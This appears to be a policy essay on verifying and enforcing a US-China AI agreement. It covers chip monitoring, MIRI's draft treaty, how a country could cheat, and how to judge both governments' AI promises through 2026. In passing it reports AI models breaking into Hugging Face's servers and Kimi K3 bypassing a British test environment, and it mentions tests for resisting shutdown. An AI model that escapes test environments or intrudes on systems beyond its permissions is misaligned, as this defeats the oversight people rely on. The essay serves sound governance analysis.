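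A mismatch would not prove cheating, since chips break and technicians make mistakes. The inspectors would ask for an explanation, repeat more jobs and interview the staff. If they were still not satisfied, the other government would have to decide whether to impose sanctions, resume its own training or do something harsher. Researchers have paid less attention to this last stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, covers detection but leaves open what response would deter cheating.

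### Three families of methods

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification that they regard as complementary. Oversight-based methods rely on people who visit, audit and ask questions. Proof-based methods use mathematics to show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Infrastructure-based methods monitor the chips, cables and buildings that AI depends on.

| Family | What the other side learns | Secrets at risk | How ready it is |
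|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | How many chips a site has and what its staff say they did | Code, building layouts and unrelated projects that inspectors happen to see | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Proof-based | Whether a particular claim is true | Very little if the system works, possibly model weights if it fails | Works on a small scale for less sensitive data |
| Infrastructure-based | Where chips are, how they are connected and roughly what they are doing | Locations of military sites, and the contents of chips if a monitor leaks | Ranges from ordinary cameras to devices that nobody has built |

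People can uncover things that no instrument measures, such as an order to falsify records. But an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. Employees know much more, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its main mechanisms. It also warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

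Whistleblowers are hard to protect from their own governments. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's secret nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. An engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco who told foreign inspectors about a secret military project could expect an espionage charge.

Proof-based methods require less of individuals. In the version Lawfare explains, one country runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can be certain that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. To check the cap, the program might add up the operations in a company's training records and report only whether any run exceeded 10²⁴.

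One practical tool for verifying compliance is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed-off area and signs a statement about what it ran. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips have this feature. According to the Oxford group, confidential computing already works on a limited scale when the data are not very sensitive, but extremely sensitive work would require heavy investment in more secure data centres.

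The idea has support in China too. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and says cryptography can prove both to an outsider without revealing the model's weights. A scholar's article does not commit the Chinese government, but officials who dislike foreign inspectors may find this approach easier to accept. Its main weakness is that a proof covers only the chips and records the owner presents, so it can show that a declared data centre obeyed the cap, but not that there is no undeclared one.

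One infrastructure-based method shows roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal from a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine can then reply in its place.

Scher and Thiergart consider restricting the connections between chips especially promising. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but a model answering questions needs to send out only text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve users but would be of little use in a large training run. The inspectors would need access to the building but not to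 any code.

### What could work now and what needs years

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although they say the vast majority of the methods they describe require years of development. Physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips, watching exits and interviewing staff as soon as governments let them in, and engineers could probably restrict the connections between chips with minor changes to existing equipment.

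Other methods would take longer. One is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. A protective case would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also say that work on data centres trusted by both governments must start early. Compute accounting may depend on these data centres, because whoever repeats a company's training job handles its code and data.

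Those estimates date from November 2024, so the secure processor might be ready by now if a government had paid for it then. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security features that would let outsiders monitor chips remotely, so they still thought two to five years was the best estimate.

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is somewhat more optimistic, despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It concludes that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with a serious effort, could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development. But much of the engineering is at an early stage. Cankaya's *A System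 Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that rival countries could add to existing data centres without exposing their secrets, but the paper is a working draft that asks experts to point out its mistakes.

Export controls might produce some of the tools sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. Avellar and Grunewald think American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could have these checks working in about a year, and that the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement. But the politics would be very different. Export checks apply to foreign buyers and help Washington enforce a policy Beijing considers hostile. In a mutual agreement, American companies would have to accept the same checks on their own,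 much larger stock of chips.

An agreement in 2027 would depend mostly on foreign inspectors visiting data centres, which security officials in both countries would strongly oppose. Methods that could replace most of these visits will not be ready for years, so governments would have to either accept the visits or wait.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty shows what thorough verification would involve. It is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

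The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council could act only if both agreed, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections. The head of that body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries would accept inspections under rules that the United States and China controlled. This arrangement reflects which countries have the AI chips, but it gives countries such as India or Brazil little protection if the two favour themselves.

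The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and data but not remove any storage devices. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train one further. The technical body could make exceptions for systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

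These limits are severe. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the cap allows, and by mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and because better methods will make small runs more powerful.

To enforce the cap, each country would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and put it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They would announce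 any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but Beijing would not want it to sign a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an arrangement that involves the United States.

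Counting chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer, so the draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would also check that the code used only methods from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

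This part of the plan is weaker now that AI systems do a good deal of AI research. A government can make progress with a few trusted supervisors and many chips, and interviewing every leading scientist might not reveal such a project. The draft also lets people keep running existing models, and the models that exist in December 2026 are far better at research than those of 2025.

A government that discovered an illegal training run would have to report and halt it. If it suspected another country of hiding one, it could seek a challenge inspection, which is an unscheduled visit to a suspicious site. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a motive. If a dispute process then failed, other countries could use diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually act to disrupt the project. At that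 point the treaty would work much like the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, although countries would have a clearer idea of what might provoke an attack.

The rules for challenge inspections seem to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites, which is a serious flaw. The council has to approve each inspection, and its decisions to act require consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on those in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and it is embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing.

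| Part of the draft treaty | What replaces trust in promises | What each side must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Sales records, satellites and inspections | That the rival did not hide a large stock beforehand |
| Obeying the training cap | Inspectors on site and monitoring of chips | The monitoring equipment, and the guess that runs below the cap are safe |
| Making new chips | Monitoring of factories | That there is no secret factory |
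| Restricting research | Interviews, whistleblowers and a list of approved methods | That scientists tell the truth and AI systems are not doing the work unseen |
| Investigating a suspicion | Challenge inspections and each country's own intelligence | That the accused country will not block or delay a visit |
| Responding to a breach | Sanctions, then disruption | That the accuser is honest and the response stays limited |

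### How a determined country could cheat

A government could build a data centre without declaring it. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100 chips is easy to find because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. The evidence for these estimates is thin. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that researchers have barely studied how well a country could hide a site if it tried.

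A hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. One such run would not be a disaster, because the cap is so low. A run a hundred times as large, which is closer to frontier scale, would take the same site more than three years. But small sites that are far apart can increasingly work together as one. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

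Cheating would also become easier over time, because the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft would let anyone run 10²² operations without supervision, and 16 chips could do so in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of normal progress. A government that stopped its published research but continued in secret could gain a large advantage without buying any chips.

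Military secrecy may be the hardest problem politically. American security agencies and the Chinese army both use AI, and neither would readily let a rival's inspectors into its computer rooms. If an agreement exempted military sites, a government that wanted to cheat would do it there. If it included them, generals would worry about both leaks and attacks. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips are easier to disable when they are concentrated in declared facilities, but generals would fear that a rival could use the list of those facilities to choose targets.

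Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in American law as a precedent for making private companies comply. But the act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let either country keep inspectors out of whichever building mattered most.

Governments can also abuse the verification tools they operate. Records of who does AI research and what every chip is doing could help a government control its scientists or companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could use the tools for harm, and that publishing research on verification could help evaders.

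The two countries would also distrust each other's verification equipment. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American politicians had proposed adding location tracking to exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. A Chinese official who suspects an ordinary American chip will be even more suspicious of an American device built to report what the chip is doing, and Americans would feel the same about a Chinese device.

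*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the jobs that the owner declared. Governments could also install monitors in pairs, one made by each country, and let each side take apart a random sample of the other's.

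AI makes such monitoring equipment less secure because models can now find and exploit flaws in its software cheaply. Many proof-based methods also rely on cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms their recent discoveries affect. Designers of monitors should therefore use the newer cryptographic standards and plan to replace them if necessary.

### What arms control can teach

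The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty might have covered underground explosions too, but these were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without visiting the site. The United States asked for at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes. The two countries then conducted hundreds more tests underground and kept developing new warheads.

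AI negotiators are likely to face the same temptation to ban what is easy to see. Large data centres are easier to see than research, so a first agreement would probably cap large training runs and leave research unrestricted. That would be worth having, but it would soon need replacing because computing operations are becoming three times as productive each year.

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international inspectors supervised their destruction. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and investigators from the UN and the treaty's inspection agency held the Syrian government responsible. Destroying the declared chemicals surely saved lives, but it did not show that Syria had declared everything. Russia, Syria's ally, then used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the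 investigators' mandate. In a US-China council where each member has a veto, either country could end an investigation in the same way.

China has accepted hundreds of international inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, but it has never signed a nuclear arms treaty that let American inspectors into its bases, as the Soviet Union did in 1987. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, but this is a weak precedent because the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, do not have to open their military sites.

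Limits on AI are harder to verify and maintain than limits on weapons. A missile has one purpose, but the same chips can translate documents one week and train a forbidden model the next, so inspectors have to monitor what the chips do as well as count them. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but they cannot confirm that nobody kept a copy of a model's weights. A limit on the computing power used for training also weakens over time, because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the superpowers agreed to in 1974, by contrast, represents the same explosive power today.

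A single verification failure could also matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. Syria's hidden sarin was a catastrophe for one town, but the Chemical Weapons Convention survived. If an uncontrolled superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, even one successful secret project would be too many, so a success rate that is good by the standards of arms control would not be enough.

In one respect, AI is easier to control than chemical weapons. Many countries can make sarin from fairly common chemicals, but only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips. That advantage is temporary, because China is building its own chip industry and millions more chips are made each year. Governments that might ever want an agreement should start tracking those chips now, even before they decide what to limit.

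## Judging the promises the two governments have made so far

China and the United States have not agreed to any inspections of each other's AI, so for now each has to judge the other by what it has promised and how it has kept earlier promises. A promise is easier to rely on if both governments have published the same text, if the text is specific enough for everyone to recognise a breach, if the other side could detect one, and if breaking it would cost something. The main examples do very differently on these tests:

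| Promise | Same public text? | Specific? | Can the other side check? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hacking for commercial gain, 2015 | Yes | Fairly, but it depends on the hacker's purpose | Partly, by investigating break-ins | Possible sanctions and criminal charges |
| No militarisation of the Spratly Islands, 2015 | No, only a spoken statement by Xi | No | Yes, by satellite | Low |
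| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Yes | Very | Yes, through inspectors | High for Iran, low for the US |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | None stated |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Nearly | It has a date but no published agenda | Yes, since both would attend | None stated |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Nearly | No | Only by testing or using it | None stated |
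| Human involvement in military AI decisions, November 2026 | No | No | No | None stated |

A kept promise is also stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the government was tempted to break it. A government that attends a meeting it wanted to attend anyway has shown very little about whether it can be trusted.

### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, and by the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to hold talks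 on cybercrime twice a year and set up a hotline.

The hacking did decline. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. The criminal charges may have helped, and so may Xi's reorganisation of the army, which made it harder for officers to hack for private profit. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so part of the measured decline may be due to some hackers becoming better at hiding.

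By late 2018, American officials believed that China was breaking the accord. In November, Rob Joyce of the NSA said Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the two countries had agreed. The next month, US prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computers. Beijing called the accusations fabricated and said the United States was itself a major cyber-spy. Neither government has accepted the other's version, and no neutral body had the job of deciding between them.

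The accord's wording made this dispute likely because it did not ban ordinary espionage. To prove a violation, an investigator had to show why someone had stolen a file as well as who had done it. A Chinese spy who copied the plans of an aircraft engine could have wanted them for the air force or for a state-owned manufacturer. The accord also doesn't clearly cover distillation, because a customer who puts millions of questions to a model is using a service the company sells, even if the customer breaks its terms.

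Even so, American companies probably suffered fewer thefts for two or three years, and Washington gave up little in return, since it said it did not steal secrets for its companies anyway. An AI agreement that lasted as long could be worth having, because Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger. But unlike the companies robbed in 2018, people might not recover from a breach that let someone build an uncontrolled superintelligence.

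### What happened to the promises on the Spratlys and Iran

At the press conference where he announced the hacking accord, Xi also said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands. China was building artificial islands there, in a part of the South China Sea that several of its neighbours also claim. By the end of 2016, satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven of the artificial islands. In 2018, American reports citing intelligence described anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them.

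China says that the islands are its own territory, that the weapons are defensive, and that the real militarisation comes from American warships sailing nearby. In 2016 its Defence Ministry compared the guns to a slingshot that someone gets ready when a stranger swaggers up to the door. Xi's wording also supports China's case, because he described an intention, which can change, and never put it into a joint text. But he must have known how his listeners would understand him. The penalty was small. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise.

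The American example is the agreement Iran reached in July 2015 with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits.

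Trump argued that the Iran nuclear deal was bad because important limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. His supporters add that it was never a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a March 2015 letter that the next president could cancel it. That is a fair legal defence of leaving the deal, but it gives Beijing no reason to rely on an AI agreement with Trump after his term ends in January 2029.

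Iran's commitments in the nuclear deal did well on all four tests. The text was long and public, inspectors could check Iran's compliance, and Iran would lose billions of dollars if it cheated. But the negotiators designed the penalties mainly for Iranian cheating, and the United States could simply leave. An AI agreement between equals would need to penalize either side for leaving, or at least make leaving slow. The New START arms treaty of 2010 required three months' notice of withdrawal. That would not help much with AI, since the best Chinese and American public models are only about three months apart.

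### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi were more definite that November in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. In September, China had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that contained a similar line and had the backing of about 60 countries. Chinese officials may have objected to other parts of that document, or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

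Nobody can check the promise made in Lima to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither country would let foreigners inspect the systems that launch its missiles. The promise also doesn't cover AI that advises the person who decides. In September 1983 a Soviet computer showed American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Someone in his position today might have an AI system that gave a persuasive explanation of why the attack was real, and a president who believed it and ordered a launch would not have broken the promise.

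The statement is still more dependable than its text suggests, because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war or take that decision from him. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that either would give up an advantage he wanted.

The two countries agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to put to sceptical Americans, but it will not encourage Chinese officials, who can also read it, to speak freely.

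After the summit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a commentary that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* analysed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. By July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were explaining the planned talks as a sign of American weakness. They said Washington feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. A government can use such a story to make talks acceptable at home, but it may then find concessions harder to defend because it has described its rival as frightened.

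### The two texts from Washington

On September 20, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he made the proposal to Chinese officials during trade talks in Manhattan and that chip export controls were not part of it. Leaving them out made agreement easier. China's Commerce Ministry later described a discussion within those talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently did not count the two governments' earlier AI talks in Geneva.

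Both governments announced the results of the summit. The White House wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), can be compared with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026):

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
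| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The two versions are close in substance. The White House uses "SI" for AI in general, so the channel presumably covers the same events in both texts. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and the Chinese list does not use the term. Either American officials overstated what Xi had accepted, or Beijing ignored the agreed term within a day. Neither would matter much by itself, but the discrepancy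 is a reason to be careful when only one government reports what both have agreed.

Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

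Recent events show how much depends on the definition of an incident. In July OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, and American officials could have decided that this didn't concern Beijing because the company isn't Chinese. Chinese officials could have decided that it didn't concern Washington when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment. The encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5 probably affect Chinese networks too, yet there is no public sign that Washington used the channel to warn Beijing about them. Washington might not count the discovery of a flaw as an incident, and American spies might have preferred that China not know.

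On October 2, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, called for clearer rules in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post on what the next talks should cover. It argued that the two countries first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. They should then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. The account insisted that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. It also asked for China's full participation in discussions about AI and for other countries to have more of a voice.

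These conditions are close to the four tests, and a government that planned to ignore the channel would have little reason to promote them. The account often hints at official thinking, but the government can disown it, so the post is not a commitment. Beijing would also find it hard to keep a duty to report, for the same reasons that officials in Wuhan silenced a doctor in 2020, and the post proposes no penalty for failing to report.

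Trump showed less interest in rules. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he agreed to the alert system, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His reluctance is consistent with the agreement, which requires no limits on anyone's AI, but it suggests that he accepted the system partly because it would not slow American companies down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

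Another promise on the Chinese list could matter for AI. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an American and a Chinese drone collided near Taiwan, officers from the two sides would probably need to talk to each other before they consulted AI specialists.

### Whether the dialogue has met and the channel works

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as promised. On October 8 a reporter asked when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and China's Foreign Ministry told him to ask the department in charge (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, 2026). On November 10 Bessent said Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. On November 24, five days after the leaders met,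 a photo caption in an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next session as set for November (Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

The governments may have counted a conversation in Shenzhen as the session, or officials may have met privately. They were more open about trade. On November 19 China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after their May summit, had held its first meeting, by video, on November 13 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Beijing can evidently announce a meeting within a week when it wants to.

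The incident channel is even harder to judge. Bessent said in November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, but neither government has publicly described a test of it or a message sent through it. People in other countries whose safety depends on the channel therefore cannot tell whether it works. It could be working well in secret, since officials might speak more frankly if they knew their warnings would stay private.

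### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". If so, this was the two countries' most important AI promise since Lima, and it covered far more than nuclear weapons.

But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it that Bessent gave in one interview. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version is extremely strict. It would make the navy change how it uses a gun that many American warships carry. The gun can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. The second version is very weak, because a general could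 approve a whole campaign and then let machines choose every target for days.

The Pentagon's behaviour fits only the weaker version. Earlier in the year it fought Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If, as Amodei says, a person makes the final decision about each strike, the weaker version would not have saved the children in Minab. A person who is "involved" might study the evidence for an hour or press a button every minute and a half.

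China's published record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement about military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had said much the same in July about AI in general.

Perhaps the leaders did agree and Beijing chose to keep quiet, or perhaps Bessent turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment. China's silence is more significant because Beijing published its earlier promise about AI and weapons in the 2024 Lima statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week later neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Until China confirms the agreement, other countries should treat it as an American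 official's account of a conversation.

On the same trip, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi sounded more cooperative but did not publicly offer to limit any Chinese project, so neither leader has yet made an AI promise that would require his country to give up much.

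### The sceptics' case

Sceptics expect distrust to defeat these efforts. Of the many precedents they can cite, the most relevant concern emergency lines. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. Beijing said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. China had already cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change and illegal drugs in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

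Chinese leaders have cut off communication when they were angry, which is when a crisis line is most needed. They can answer that the US provoked them each time, but an AI accident might well happen during such a quarrel. The US has not been a steady partner either. The cybercrime talks created in 2015 met three times under Obama and once in Trump's first year. In 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

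Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Friendly leaders can reach an agreement quickly, but the remark offers little reassurance about what happens when one of them leaves office. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and a new quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks as well.

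Keeping easy promises is weak evidence that a government can be trusted, because an untrustworthy government would keep them too. This limits the common proposal that countries begin with something easy and learn to trust each other. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, for example, told Ng that early results on farm trade could build mutual trust. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is reliable, meaning that it would keep an important promise even when tempted to break it. Suppose also that a reliable China would hold a promised meeting 95% of the time and an unreliable one 90% of the time. If the meeting takes place, the official should raise the 50% only to 51%. Ten such meetings in a row would raise it to about 63%, even if each counted as separate evidence, which is still below the 67% confidence a country needs before it holds back in the basic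 assurance game.

The official would learn more from a missed meeting. It would lower the chance that China is reliable from 50% to 33%, because a reliable government rarely misses one. If China instead kept a difficult promise, which a reliable government would keep 90% of the time and an unreliable one only 30%, the chance would rise from 50% to 75%. Chinese officials can make the same calculations about the United States. The percentages are invented, but with any similar ones, friendly meetings are a slow way to find out whether a rival will keep a difficult promise.

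### What small steps can teach

A better justification for small steps is that they produce knowledge that a larger agreement would need. For years the US Senate did not approve the 1974 treaty with the Soviet Union on underground nuclear tests, partly because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country brought their instruments to the other's test site, in Nevada and in what is now Kazakhstan, and measured one explosion at each. They learned how well the methods worked without needing to believe that the other government was honest. The two governments then agreed on new rules for checking compliance, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

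AI officials could copy this cheaply by testing the same model. American and Chinese teams could each download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo, run the same tests for hacking or resisting shutdown, and compare their results. Neither government would have to reveal a secret model. If the Americans called the model's behaviour a serious loss of control and the Chinese called it a minor fault, they would have found a disagreement that could otherwise surface during an emergency. The teams would have to choose the tests carefully, because a detailed hacking test can also teach people how to hack.

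The two governments also need to practise using the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, operators sent test messages every hour. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it on the first day of the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. China and the United States could announce each month how many tests they had run, without publishing the messages. Other countries would then at least know that someone was answering.

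There may not be enough time for this. The nuclear test treaty took 16 years to come into force, and AI companies may automate most of their own research much sooner. Comparing test results would also not by itself slow a dangerous project. But a joint test could take only weeks, and without one, negotiators who wanted a larger agreement would have to settle the definitions and methods during an emergency.

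Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could remove much of the doubt about Shenzhen by stating in one published sentence, in English and Chinese, which military decisions a person must make.
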